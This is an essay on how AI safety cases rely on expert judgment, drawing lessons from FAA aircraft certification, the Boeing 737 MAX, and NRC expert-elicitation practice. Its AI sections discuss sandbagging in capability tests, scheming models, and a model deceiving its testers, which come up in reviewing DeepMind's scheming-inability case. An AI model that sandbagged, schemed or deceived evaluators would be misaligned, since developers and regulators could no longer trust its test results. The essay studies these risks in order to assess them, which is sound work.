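# Which parts of an AI safety argument can rest on expert judgment

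## What a safety argument is and where judgment enters it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, increasingly publish their reasons for thinking a new model is safe enough to use. Part of that reasoning rests on tests, and the rest depends on expert judgment, which is a specialist's conclusion that goes beyond what the recorded evidence and stated rules settle. For example, a specialist may conclude that an attacker would need a certain skill, or that the testers tried hard enough to find that skill in the model. Aviation regulators also rely on expert judgment, and AI developers have begun to borrow from older industries a format that makes it easier to see where an argument depends on it.

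### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that it is an argument about outcomes. A checklist of good practices or a folder of test results is not a safety case, because the developer still has to explain why it shows that the system is safe enough. The argument starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

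A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines all three. A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence, such as that a reactor's fuel will stay intact and hold in its radioactive products during normal running and foreseeable faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and its writer should make its assumptions clear.

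Judgment can enter a safety argument as evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists expert opinion as one kind of evidence, alongside mathematical proofs and benchmark scores. Judgment can also enter through the steps of the argument, where it is harder to spot. The paper's template, for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks, relies mainly on two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, which must together cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim about something hard to observe with a claim about something testers can measure, and works only if the two are similar. The template states each of these conditions as a "side-claim" attached to the step, and much of the judgment in an AI safety case is in these side-claims.

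Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. The 1957 fire at Windscale led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and required a safety case, according to Sujan, Habli and colleagues in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016). The Office for Nuclear Regulation still requires safety cases through the conditions on site licenses. Offshore oil adopted the method after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways followed in 1994. Among AI developers, Google DeepMind proposed safety cases for its future systems and Anthropic said that they had inspired an update of its safety policy, according to *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured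 safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them, and they point out that aircraft certification, which has an excellent safety record, does not require them. Industries adopted safety cases because explicit reasoning seemed obviously better than implicit reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that AI safety cases leave out much of the original practice. Engineers develop a safety case alongside the design, from the first sketches to decommissioning. AI safety cases mostly consist of an argument, made once the model exists, that testers found nothing dangerous in it. If that is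 right, an expert assessing an AI model has less evidence than one assessing a reactor and must rely more on judgment.

### An example with five claims

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its model is too weak to help a person without technical training black out a national power grid by cyberattack. This is an inability argument, the simplest of the four types that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety Cases*; the others rest on safeguards, on the model's reliable good behavior, or on the advice of trusted AI systems. The AI Security Institute observes that developers make an inability argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Reduced to essentials, it has five claims:

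1. Causing the blackout requires ability X, here the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems.
2. The model lacks X, according to the tests.
3. The tests brought out the model's full ability.
4. The model was not holding back.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers can no longer make this argument for the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model has to argue from safeguards instead. But the AI Security Institute notes that arguments from safeguards usually contain an inability claim too, for example that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. The same five claims therefore reappear within the argument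 from safeguards.

Anyone can observe the record of past attacks and failures. Specialists use it to build risk models, which in the template by Goemans and colleagues combine an attacker, a method and a target. The developer then tests the AI model on the easiest of these, assuming that if it fails at them, it is unlikely to manage anything harder. Someone has to judge that the risk models don't leave out an easier route to harm.

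Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro contains a premise of this type. It holds that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) could cause severe harm only if it had both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. The outage was an accident, so it doesn't prove that a hostile model could do the same on purpose, but it shows that ordinary oversight can let through a single change big enough to cause severe harm.

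**Claim 2.** A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers cannot try a model on a real grid, so they use proxy tasks, often "capture-the-flag" puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The scores are observations that a machine can record, but someone has to judge whether the puzzles resemble the real attack closely enough and where to set the pass mark. Goemans and colleagues would rather set the pass mark by measuring how people of different skill levels do on the same puzzles, but volunteers lack a real attacker's motives. The alternative is to ask experts how well a given attacker would score. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model happens to be bad at.

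**Claim 3** concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The observable part is a log of what the testers tried and how the scores changed. Under the template's strictest standard, testers keep going until they see no more spurious failures and extra effort brings little improvement. Someone still has to judge that nothing the testers left untried would have raised the scores much. For example, a foreign intelligence service might have a private collection of security flaws to train the model on.

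Testing cannot close this gap entirely. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists among the fundamental limits of current evaluations that they cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Clymer and colleagues ask only that the developer's own team of attackers be "sufficiently competitive" with real users at finding dangerous strategies. Whether the team meets that standard is still a judgment, but it compares two groups of people, and later events can prove it wrong.

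Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability in a test because the result would have consequences, such as the developer shutting it down. A sandbagging model and a weak one can produce the same scores. To tell them apart, testers can train the model on worked examples of the task and see whether it improves. If it doesn't, it probably lacks the ability, but the examples may have suited it badly or the training may not have worked, so someone has to judge how likely those explanations are.

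Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* shows why this needs its own claim. One kind of elicitation puts a limit on what human users could get out of the model. Another puts a limit on what the model itself might do on the inputs it gets in real use, and a team could do the first very well without having started on the second. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues still called sandbagging hypothetical and thought the frontier models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of it. That was itself an expert judgment, and it needs renewing with each generation of models.

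Almost nothing in Claim 5 is observable, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed frequency. People have to estimate how much risk remains and decide how much is tolerable. The illustrative limits in the literature differ widely. Buhl and colleagues use a yearly probability of one in ten million for an event that kills at least a thousand people. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% for a catastrophe during the deployment period. If that period is a year, the second limit is ten thousand times looser, and no one could determine which to adopt by testing the model.

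### What expert judgment is not

People use the phrase loosely, and it is worth separating from three things that can pass for it.

One is an assumption that nobody examined. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had met a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, which took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that a widespread assumption fatally undermined this work: the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown for thirty years. Those thirty years were evidence, and an engineer could have based a judgment on them by writing down which faults the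 record could rule out and which it couldn't. Other engineers could then have disagreed.

A premise can also be labelled as having stronger support than it has. The Gemini safety case marks the need for situational awareness as resting on "expert consensus", but Barrett and colleagues found that the two sources cited support only a weaker point, that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Another premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, was labelled "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found that its support was a short paragraph, which they describe as "an intuitive analogy". Goemans and colleagues are more open and mark several of their side-claims as assumptions without evidence, so a reader can at least see those and object.

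A specialist who marks a model's answers against a written scheme is making a measurement, roughly as an instrument would, rather than an expert judgment. A second specialist can mark the same answers, and their rate of agreement shows how far to trust the marks. The grader needs judgment when the scheme doesn't cover a case, such as when deciding whether a flawed attack plan would still have helped someone.

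A safety argument also depends on decisions about values, and expertise in malware gives nobody a special right to say how many deaths are tolerable. Goemans and colleagues call setting the acceptable level of risk a "normative exercise" and leave it to others. Google DeepMind has likewise written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that society has reached no such consensus, so the company must at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers. For their own review, they had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They seem to be right. A company can reasonably decline to decide for everyone which harms are severe, but nobody can check its safety claim if it doesn't say what it means by "severe".

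### Four jobs that judgment does

Even after those exclusions, experts do at least four jobs in a safety case, and these jobs can go wrong in different ways.

*Framing the question* means deciding which system, uses and harms the argument is about. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the "AI model" in the Gemini case was the bare language model or the model plus its tools and memory. It was also unclear to them whether "internal deployment" covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees. Framing errors are dangerous because no test result will reveal them; a system can do well on tests that address the wrong question.

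*Weighing evidence* means deciding how strongly a mixed body of results supports a claim. It produces a belief, and OpenAI's conclusion about Astra, reached after further evaluations, begins "We now believe". Attempts to make weighing more formal have had limited success. For each piece of evidence, Barrett and colleagues asked whether it would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. The two people who did this valued the discipline but found the outputs "not directly useful". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same assurance method to a cyber inability argument, also reports that confidence is hard to quantify.

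*Estimating a quantity* is a narrower job. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, gives an example. Given quite favorable evidence, its author could imagine putting the probability that a model is scheming (secretly working against its developers) at about 3%. To get the existential risk down to 0.25%, the developer would then need further evidence that favors safety by 13 to 1. The arithmetic is correct, since odds of 3 to 97 divided by 13 come to about 0.24%, but the result is only as reliable as the 3%, which is one person's estimate. An advantage of estimates is that they can be scored for accuracy if the truth eventually becomes known.

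*Declaring a list complete* is probably the hardest of the four to check, because a list of any length could still be missing a danger, and one omission makes the declaration false. Goemans and colleagues ensure completeness by logic at one point, when they divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, since every attack must be one or the other. But nobody can list the novel attacks in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release. Elsewhere, logic can't ensure completeness. They ask, "How many evaluation setups are enough?", and suggest that this sort of uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. In the blackout example, the claim that the attack requires X depends on a complete list of routes to the harm, and the claim that the tests brought out the model's full ability depends on a complete list of elicitation methods.

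So more testing can reduce the judgment a safety case needs, but can't eliminate it. Judgment also matters more as models improve. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and sandbagging matter more there. If a model scores near zero, an expert can be quite wrong about elicitation without changing the conclusion, but the same error could reverse it if the score is close to the threshold. The question is therefore which claims in a safety case can rest on expert judgment, within what limits, and how to check the experts.

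## How aviation certification limits engineering judgment

American aviation regulators have set written limits on expert judgment for more than forty years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of every new American airliner, and its main guidance on the safety of aircraft systems is Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The FAA states on the first page that engineering and operational judgment "form the basis of any showing of compliance". Much of the rest explains when that judgment is not enough. In certification, engineering judgment means the expert judgment of qualified engineers within limits that the rules set.

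The circular is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method. But the regulation behind it, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation rules, is binding and requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that every catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable".

The FAA introduced structured analysis to support engineers' judgment rather than replace it. *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first version of the circular, explained that aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers sometimes struggled to judge what a failure would do, just as more came to depend on their getting it right. The decision that a design complied still rested on "the technical judgment of FAA pilots and engineers".

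### Severity, probability and one in a billion

The analysis starts from failure conditions. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people and is caused by one or more failures or errors. The manufacturer lists these conditions and sorts them into classes by severity. The FAA sets a maximum probability for each class, with lower maximums for more severe classes.

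| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability, in words | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
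| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

Engineers have to use judgment twice before any of these numbers applies. They must decide that the list of failure conditions is complete, which the FAA says takes experienced engineering judgment, and they must put each condition in a class, which it calls "necessarily qualitative". The boundaries between classes can be vague. The FAA once proposed defining a "small number" of fatal injuries as one, but dropped the definition after Airbus, Boeing and others objected. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule the FAA published with the circular, explains that estimating whether a failure would kill one person or several is difficult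 and depends on context.

One in a billion began as a share of a risk budget. According to the FAA, British regulators worked it out from the standard they wrote for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That left a budget of one in ten million for all such hazards together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airliner has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

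10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was an assumption that simplified the calculation. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times the budget. The figure began as a judgment, and the FAA keeps it because airliners designed to it, and to the other rules around it, have been acceptably safe over decades of service.

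Nobody could confirm the figure directly for a new design, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. Manufacturers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures can combine, using assumptions that someone has to defend.

### When judgment is not enough

For a minor failure condition, an engineer's appraisal of the design and its installation can be sufficient. For hazardous and catastrophic ones, paragraph 7.5.4 of the circular calls for a detailed safety analysis, usually with numbers. The FAA accepts experienced judgment and qualitative analysis instead in only two situations. One is a very simple and conventional installation, where "conventional" means that the system's function, technology and use are the same as, or close to, those of approved systems in common use. The other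 is a complex system that the manufacturer can rigorously show to be similar to an existing one in every relevant respect, including how it is installed. The manufacturer must also demonstrate that the older system complies, which would be hard for a company that has only seen a competitor's system from the outside, because it typically requires the complete design data.

Someone still has to judge whether a system is complex. The FAA defines a complex system as one whose operation or failures are difficult to understand without analytical methods, and it warns against judging complexity by the amount of software. For example, a device that predicts windshear (a sudden change in wind) may contain complicated software, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

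Dismissing a failure altogether is even harder. Under the principle of fail-safe design, engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. Paragraph 7.3.2 lets a manufacturer leave a failure out only where "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not happen. The FAA also forbids using probabilities to reach that conclusion. This seems wise, because a manufacturer could otherwise get around the ban on single failures by multiplying together a few small estimates for events that nobody has ever recorded.

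The wording also requires unanimity, which an average of experts' opinions can't establish. If nine engineers think a part cannot break and a tenth can describe how it might, the average is still reassuring, but the manufacturer can no longer claim that any experienced person would agree. But the FAA does not require anyone to look for the tenth engineer, and in practice the test is whether FAA staff accept the claim.

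The FAA also counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. For example, a fault in a shared power supply could stop two pumps at once, so the second pump would not protect against that fault.

Under paragraph 7.9, the manufacturer must identify and justify the assumptions, data and analytical techniques behind its conclusions. It can validate an assumption from experience with the same or a similar system, provided it allows for the differences. If it can't validate a critical assumption, the FAA says it can either build extra conservatism into the analysis or design, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were inaccurate. This guidance responds to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air accidents. The FAA describes the recommendation as being about designs that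 use new technology, where past experience helps least.

Being conservative often means assuming the worst. An engineer who can't work out every way a microchip might fail can assume that all its failures lead to the dangerous outcome. The FAA publishes a list of probabilities that manufacturers may use for weather and other flight conditions without having to justify them. The list has no accepted figure for some conditions, such as air colder than −70 °C. A manufacturer must treat these conditions as certain unless it has data to justify a lower probability.

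The same list includes two credible figures, differing by a factor of 2,500, for how often flights get into a condition requiring a stall warning. One is 1 in 100 flights, attributed to in-service observation, and the other is 4 in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. A manufacturer that starts with a cautious assumption can revise it later, since the FAA allows it to collect data once the aircraft is in service and then, for instance, lengthen the interval between checks.

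Failure rates for parts are rarely precise, and the FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable (paragraph 3.2.4). Even a result below one in a billion is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen (appendix A.6), so an engineer who remembers it happening on a similar aircraft can overrule the calculation.

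A low combined probability can also hide a weak part. If a backup fails without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure, the aircraft may be one more failure away from disaster. For catastrophes that take two failures, one of them latent, the 2024 rule limits the probability of each failure as well as the combination. The chance that the latent failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the remaining failure must be about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. In an FAA example, two failures have a combined probability of one in a billion, but the design still doesn't meet the rule because the latent failure has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present.

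### Who judges and who checks

The manufacturer's engineers have to show that the design complies, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must investigate every application for a type certificate (its approval of a design) and may require any tests it considers necessary for safety. It doesn't do all of this work itself. Elias (2021) notes in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress has encouraged the FAA to delegate certification to manufacturers' employees and consultants.

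Some delegates are individuals. The eCFR's *Designated engineering representatives* (section 183.29) lets a private engineer approve technical information in a particular field, such as structures or engines, within limits the FAA sets and under its general supervision. For example, an acoustics representative may approve noise measurements but may not decide that a design change has no effect on noise, so the FAA still decides whether noise must be measured.

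A draft revision of the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* sets out more of these limits. Delegates may not interpret the regulations, approve departures from FAA policy or grant exemptions. A manufacturer that wants to use unproven technology must first ask the FAA whether delegation is appropriate, and the agency usually approves plans for testing novel materials and techniques itself. The FAA also bars delegates from making "discretionary judgments of acceptability" for repairs that depart from a safety order. Delegates are mostly left to judge whether the data meet a standard that somebody else has set.

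Delegates must also check more thoroughly than the FAA does. The agency's own staff may skim a submission if they trust the applicant, but the FAA tells delegates to review all the pertinent data even then. Delegates may not sign the approval form until they have the data and understand them. Other engineers can help, but the person who signs accepts responsibility, and the FAA cannot protect that person from a lawsuit. A delegate who has doubts can pass the decision back to the FAA with a written explanation.

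Many of these delegates work for the company whose data they approve. The FAA requires the company to give them enough independence to stay objective, but the company still pays their salaries. The FAA also delegates to whole organizations, including Boeing. An authorized manufacturer has a unit of its own employees, called unit members, who act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA lets selected organizations issue some design certificates, which it never allows an individual delegate to do.

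### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The type was grounded for 20 months, according to Elias. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight control software that Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Because the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly.

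Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognize the tail's movement as a familiar fault and stop it with a procedure they already knew. Boeing therefore classified such a malfunction in normal flight as "major", according to a September 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board.

The "major" rating mattered because the FAA allows a major failure to happen about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and it bans single failures only when they would be catastrophic. A system that relied on one sensor at a time could therefore pass, with an assumption about pilots in effect taking the place of a second sensor.

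The safety board also found that Boeing had tested the assumption under conditions too easy to be realistic. In the simulator, pilots experienced the tail movement without the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the same bad readings also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test, and had found the result catastrophic. Manufacturers commonly assumed a response within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

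The FAA's review did not catch this. A panel of experts from American agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and that the documents described it in fragments. During development, Boeing had extended the software to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but the FAA staff who needed to know about these changes did not fully understand them. The agency had also delegated much of the work to Boeing. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

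As early as 1982, the FAA had listed warnings to the crew and the action they would need to take among the things an analysis must consider, and Boeing's analysis did consider them. But its conclusion about how pilots would respond was an assumption. That assumption determined how closely everyone looked at the rest of the system, and the people who could have challenged it did not have the evidence.

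### What changed after the crashes

Several reviews followed. *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (Abbott, 2021) lists common themes in their recommendations, including looking at certification as a whole, taking better account of how people behave, and improving the FAA's oversight. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020.

The most direct response to the 737 MAX crashes was to limit what the FAA can delegate to manufacturers. According to the House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020), the act bars the FAA from letting a manufacturer certify a critical design feature, including a novel or unusual one, until the agency has validated the underlying assumptions about human behavior. Since January 2022, the FAA must also approve each new unit member (a person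 who does certification work on its behalf) at companies that design aircraft, engines or propellers. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *ACSAA Section By Section* adds that the act repealed a broader form of delegation, which Congress first authorized in 2003 but the FAA never used.

Congress also told the FAA to emphasize that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times to them. The FAA did this in the 2024 circular. If a design relies on the crew to deal with a failure, the manufacturer should now verify that the warning appears, and that the crew will recognize it and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Pilots and human factors specialists should take part as appropriate, and complex situations may need a simulator or a flight test. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if the crew respond late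 or not at all. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace appropriate system design.

These changes are improvements, but the analysis still depends heavily on a judgment about people. The FAA sets no standard response time in the circular and does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If the warnings seem recognizable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis can assume that the pilots will respond successfully. So a yes-or-no judgment can still make a dangerous failure look manageable. But there should now be a record of how long the pilots were expected to take, which a reviewer can compare with how long pilots take in a simulator.

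The FAA has since changed how it supervises delegated organizations, issuing its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025) in October 2025. The FAA's accompanying *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that the new procedures prohibit interference with unit members and replace scheduled audits with risk-based checks. The FAA sets a surveillance period of one to four years based on a company's performance and the complexity of its authorization. It decides how much to check a particular delegated task by combining the task's severity with the number of corrective actions the company has yet to complete.

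That last measure counts problems somebody has already found. If nobody has noticed a company's bad assumption, there is no corrective action open for it, which was roughly the situation with MCAS. The FAA also hasn't retreated from delegation in general. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses, reports that the new procedures will eventually reduce the number of individual delegates in favor of delegated organizations, which the agency can manage more efficiently.

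### Why the limits work in aviation

Aviation has several advantages that make these limits practical. The first is service history. Airliners of the same type fly for decades and their operators record what breaks, so the FAA can ask a manufacturer to support an assumption with experience, and can find out later whether the assumption was right.

Designs also change gradually enough that engineers can compare new ones with old ones. An engineer who says that a new hydraulic pump is like an old one can list the differences, and a second engineer can check them. If engineers had no familiar designs to compare against, the exceptions in paragraph 7.5.4 would almost never apply.

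The FAA can accept that a failure will never happen if it is physically implausible enough. It is reasonable to ask what any experienced person would conclude, because engineers broadly agree on how metal cracks and fluids leak. In a field where experts disagree about the basic mechanisms, hardly any failure could be ruled out this way.

Where these advantages are missing, the FAA often doesn't require a probability. For evacuation slides and other emergency equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that it could not define suitable scenarios for the analysis. Complex software can have too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers may rely on disciplined development instead. They check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them, with more rigor where a malfunction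 would do more harm.

The FAA also leaves deliberate harm out of this analysis. Its definition of an external event covers bird strikes, lightning and cabin fires but excludes sabotage. Failure rates are useful partly because nobody chooses when a worn valve fails. A person attacking a power grid with an AI model's help would choose the moment when a failure would do the most damage, and a model trying to deceive its testers might do the same.

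## How expert estimates are formally collected and scored

Aviation engineers can check many of their judgments against decades of service, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) often can't. For example, it needs to know how hard an earthquake might shake a reactor, including shaking so strong that it occurs only once in 10,000 years on average. Nobody has measured earthquakes for nearly that long, and seismologists disagree about what the existing measurements mean.

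In the 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard for reactors in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute, funded by power companies, studied 56 of the same sites. Both used formal expert elicitation, a structured and documented process for collecting experts' estimates. They started from essentially the same data but got significantly different results. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) reports that a later review attributed the difference mainly to how each group had combined its experts' answers. A regulator who asks experts for a number therefore also has to consider how it was produced.

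### When to use formal expert elicitation

Kotra and colleagues wrote their guidance, also known as NUREG-1563, for the NRC's review of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy, which wanted to build it, would have to predict how the store would behave for thousands of years. The guidance advises considering formal expert elicitation on important matters if at least one of these conditions holds:

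- Nobody can reasonably obtain the data, or the analysis is impractical.
- The uncertainties are large and affect whether the applicant meets the standard.
- More than one model of what is going on fits the data.
- Someone has to judge whether a worst-case assumption is cautious enough.

An AI safety case could easily meet all four. But the guidance also says that expert elicitation is not an acceptable substitute for data-based analysis when an applicant could reasonably get adequate data. NRC staff had already criticized the Department of Energy for planning to rely too heavily on experts, and worried that it would use them as an excuse not to collect more evidence. Kotra and colleagues write that expert judgment "does not create knowledge" but combines what people already know.

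The recommended procedure has nine steps. The organizers define what they want to know, choose the experts, break the question into narrower ones and give everyone the same background material. They then train the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities and to watch for common biases. Each expert answers in a private session, explains the reasoning, and can revise the answers after seeing them written up. Finally, the organizers combine the answers and document everything. The subject experts get help from a specialist in statistics and decision analysis and from a generalist who understands how the results will be used.

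The experts must be willing to let the organizers publish their names with their judgments, and to disclose possible conflicts of interest. An earlier NRC study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants let experts stay anonymous.

Under the guidance, organizers may combine the experts' answers, but they must preserve each one and show how much it affected the result. If experts disagree widely, they should comment on each other's views. If they still disagree, the organizers should report each significantly different view so that analysts can test what would follow if it were right. For example, the regulator would see one engineer's warning that a part might break even if nine colleagues disagreed.

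The NRC doesn't have to accept experts' estimates just because they were collected through a sound procedure, since the experts can still be wrong. A flawed procedure does give it good reason to doubt them. The NRC's staff also continued to accept informal judgment for review, provided that the applicant explained and documented it adequately.

### SSHAC: representing the range of defensible views

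After the two earthquake studies disagreed, the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better process. That process is now also called SSHAC. The committee's 1997 report (NUREG/CR-6372) set out the principles, and the NRC added practical guidance in 2012 (NUREG-2117). The current guidance is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018).

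A SSHAC study aims to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the probability distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. This differs from the participants' average opinion, because the study should include any defensible model, even one that no participant favors.

The NRC admits that no quantitative test can prove that a study has achieved this. If there were such a test, nobody would need the study. Confidence has to come from the way people did the work, which is why the process assigns each of them a role:

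- A **proponent** argues for a particular model and defends it under questioning.
- A **resource expert** presents data impartially, including its limitations.
- An **evaluator** assesses the data and competing models, and challenges the proponents.
- An **integrator** builds a model of the hazard that represents the defensible views and the uncertainty about them.

The same people usually serve as evaluators and then as integrators. An evaluator can briefly act as a proponent, but must tell everyone about the switch and then return to being impartial. The NRC reports that this has worked well in practice, and that some experts have even proposed that the study not adopt their own models. If an evaluator keeps taking sides, the team's leader must address it, by removing that person if necessary.

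Much of the work happens around three workshops. At the first, participants identify the most important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents debate their models. The team then builds a preliminary logic tree, whose weighted branches represent alternative models or values. An analyst calculates which branches affect the hazard most. At the third workshop, the reviewers question the team about its choices.

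The team must leave out interpretations it doesn't find credible and explain why. The NRC warns against giving such interpretations a tiny weight to make the study look inclusive. It also warns against the opposite mistake of making the range too narrow, because people tend to underestimate their uncertainty and the published models may not cover everything that could happen. This second warning seems especially relevant to AI, where much of the literature on possible attacks is only a few years old.

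People also tend to stay too close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. For instance, a team's estimates might move toward the level of shaking that a reactor is already designed to withstand. The NRC therefore suggests presenting early results only in relative terms, so that the team can see which assumptions matter without seeing how strong the predicted shaking is. It also says the most effective remedy for such biases is to make experts aware of them and encourage them to resist them. It's hard to know how well this works, because nobody in a SSHAC study scores the experts' accuracy.

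The process has four levels, and the aim is the same at each.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two people | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team, which also tests a preliminary model | Individual calls, meetings or emails | Two or more |
| 3 | A team of five or more, which agrees on one logic tree | Workshops | Four to seven |
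| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each with its own logic tree, which a facilitator combines | Workshops | Four to seven |

The largest jump in cost and effort is from Level 2 to Level 3. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring. At Level 4, the facilitator often gives each logic tree equal weight but has to justify whatever weights the study uses. The study's sponsor chooses the level based on factors such as how dangerous the facility is and how much experts disagree, preferably after talking to the regulator. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked the owners of all operating American power reactors to reassess their earthquake hazard, and by 2018 every plant had a Level 3 study to rely on.

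At every level, reviewers follow the work from the start and comment on the project plan. At Level 3, they also attend the workshops and send at least one member to the team's formal working meetings. The NRC insists on involving reviewers early because a reviewer who finds a serious omission at the end may force the team to repeat almost the whole study. Early involvement might also have helped with MCAS, the 737 MAX software that FAA staff saw only in fragments.

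The reviewers check whether the team considered the full range of evidence, justified its choices and followed the process. A reviewer who would have chosen different weights should still approve the study if the team adequately justified its own. The panel states in a closure letter whether the study meets the requirements. The regulator can then accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it.

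### Cooke's classical model

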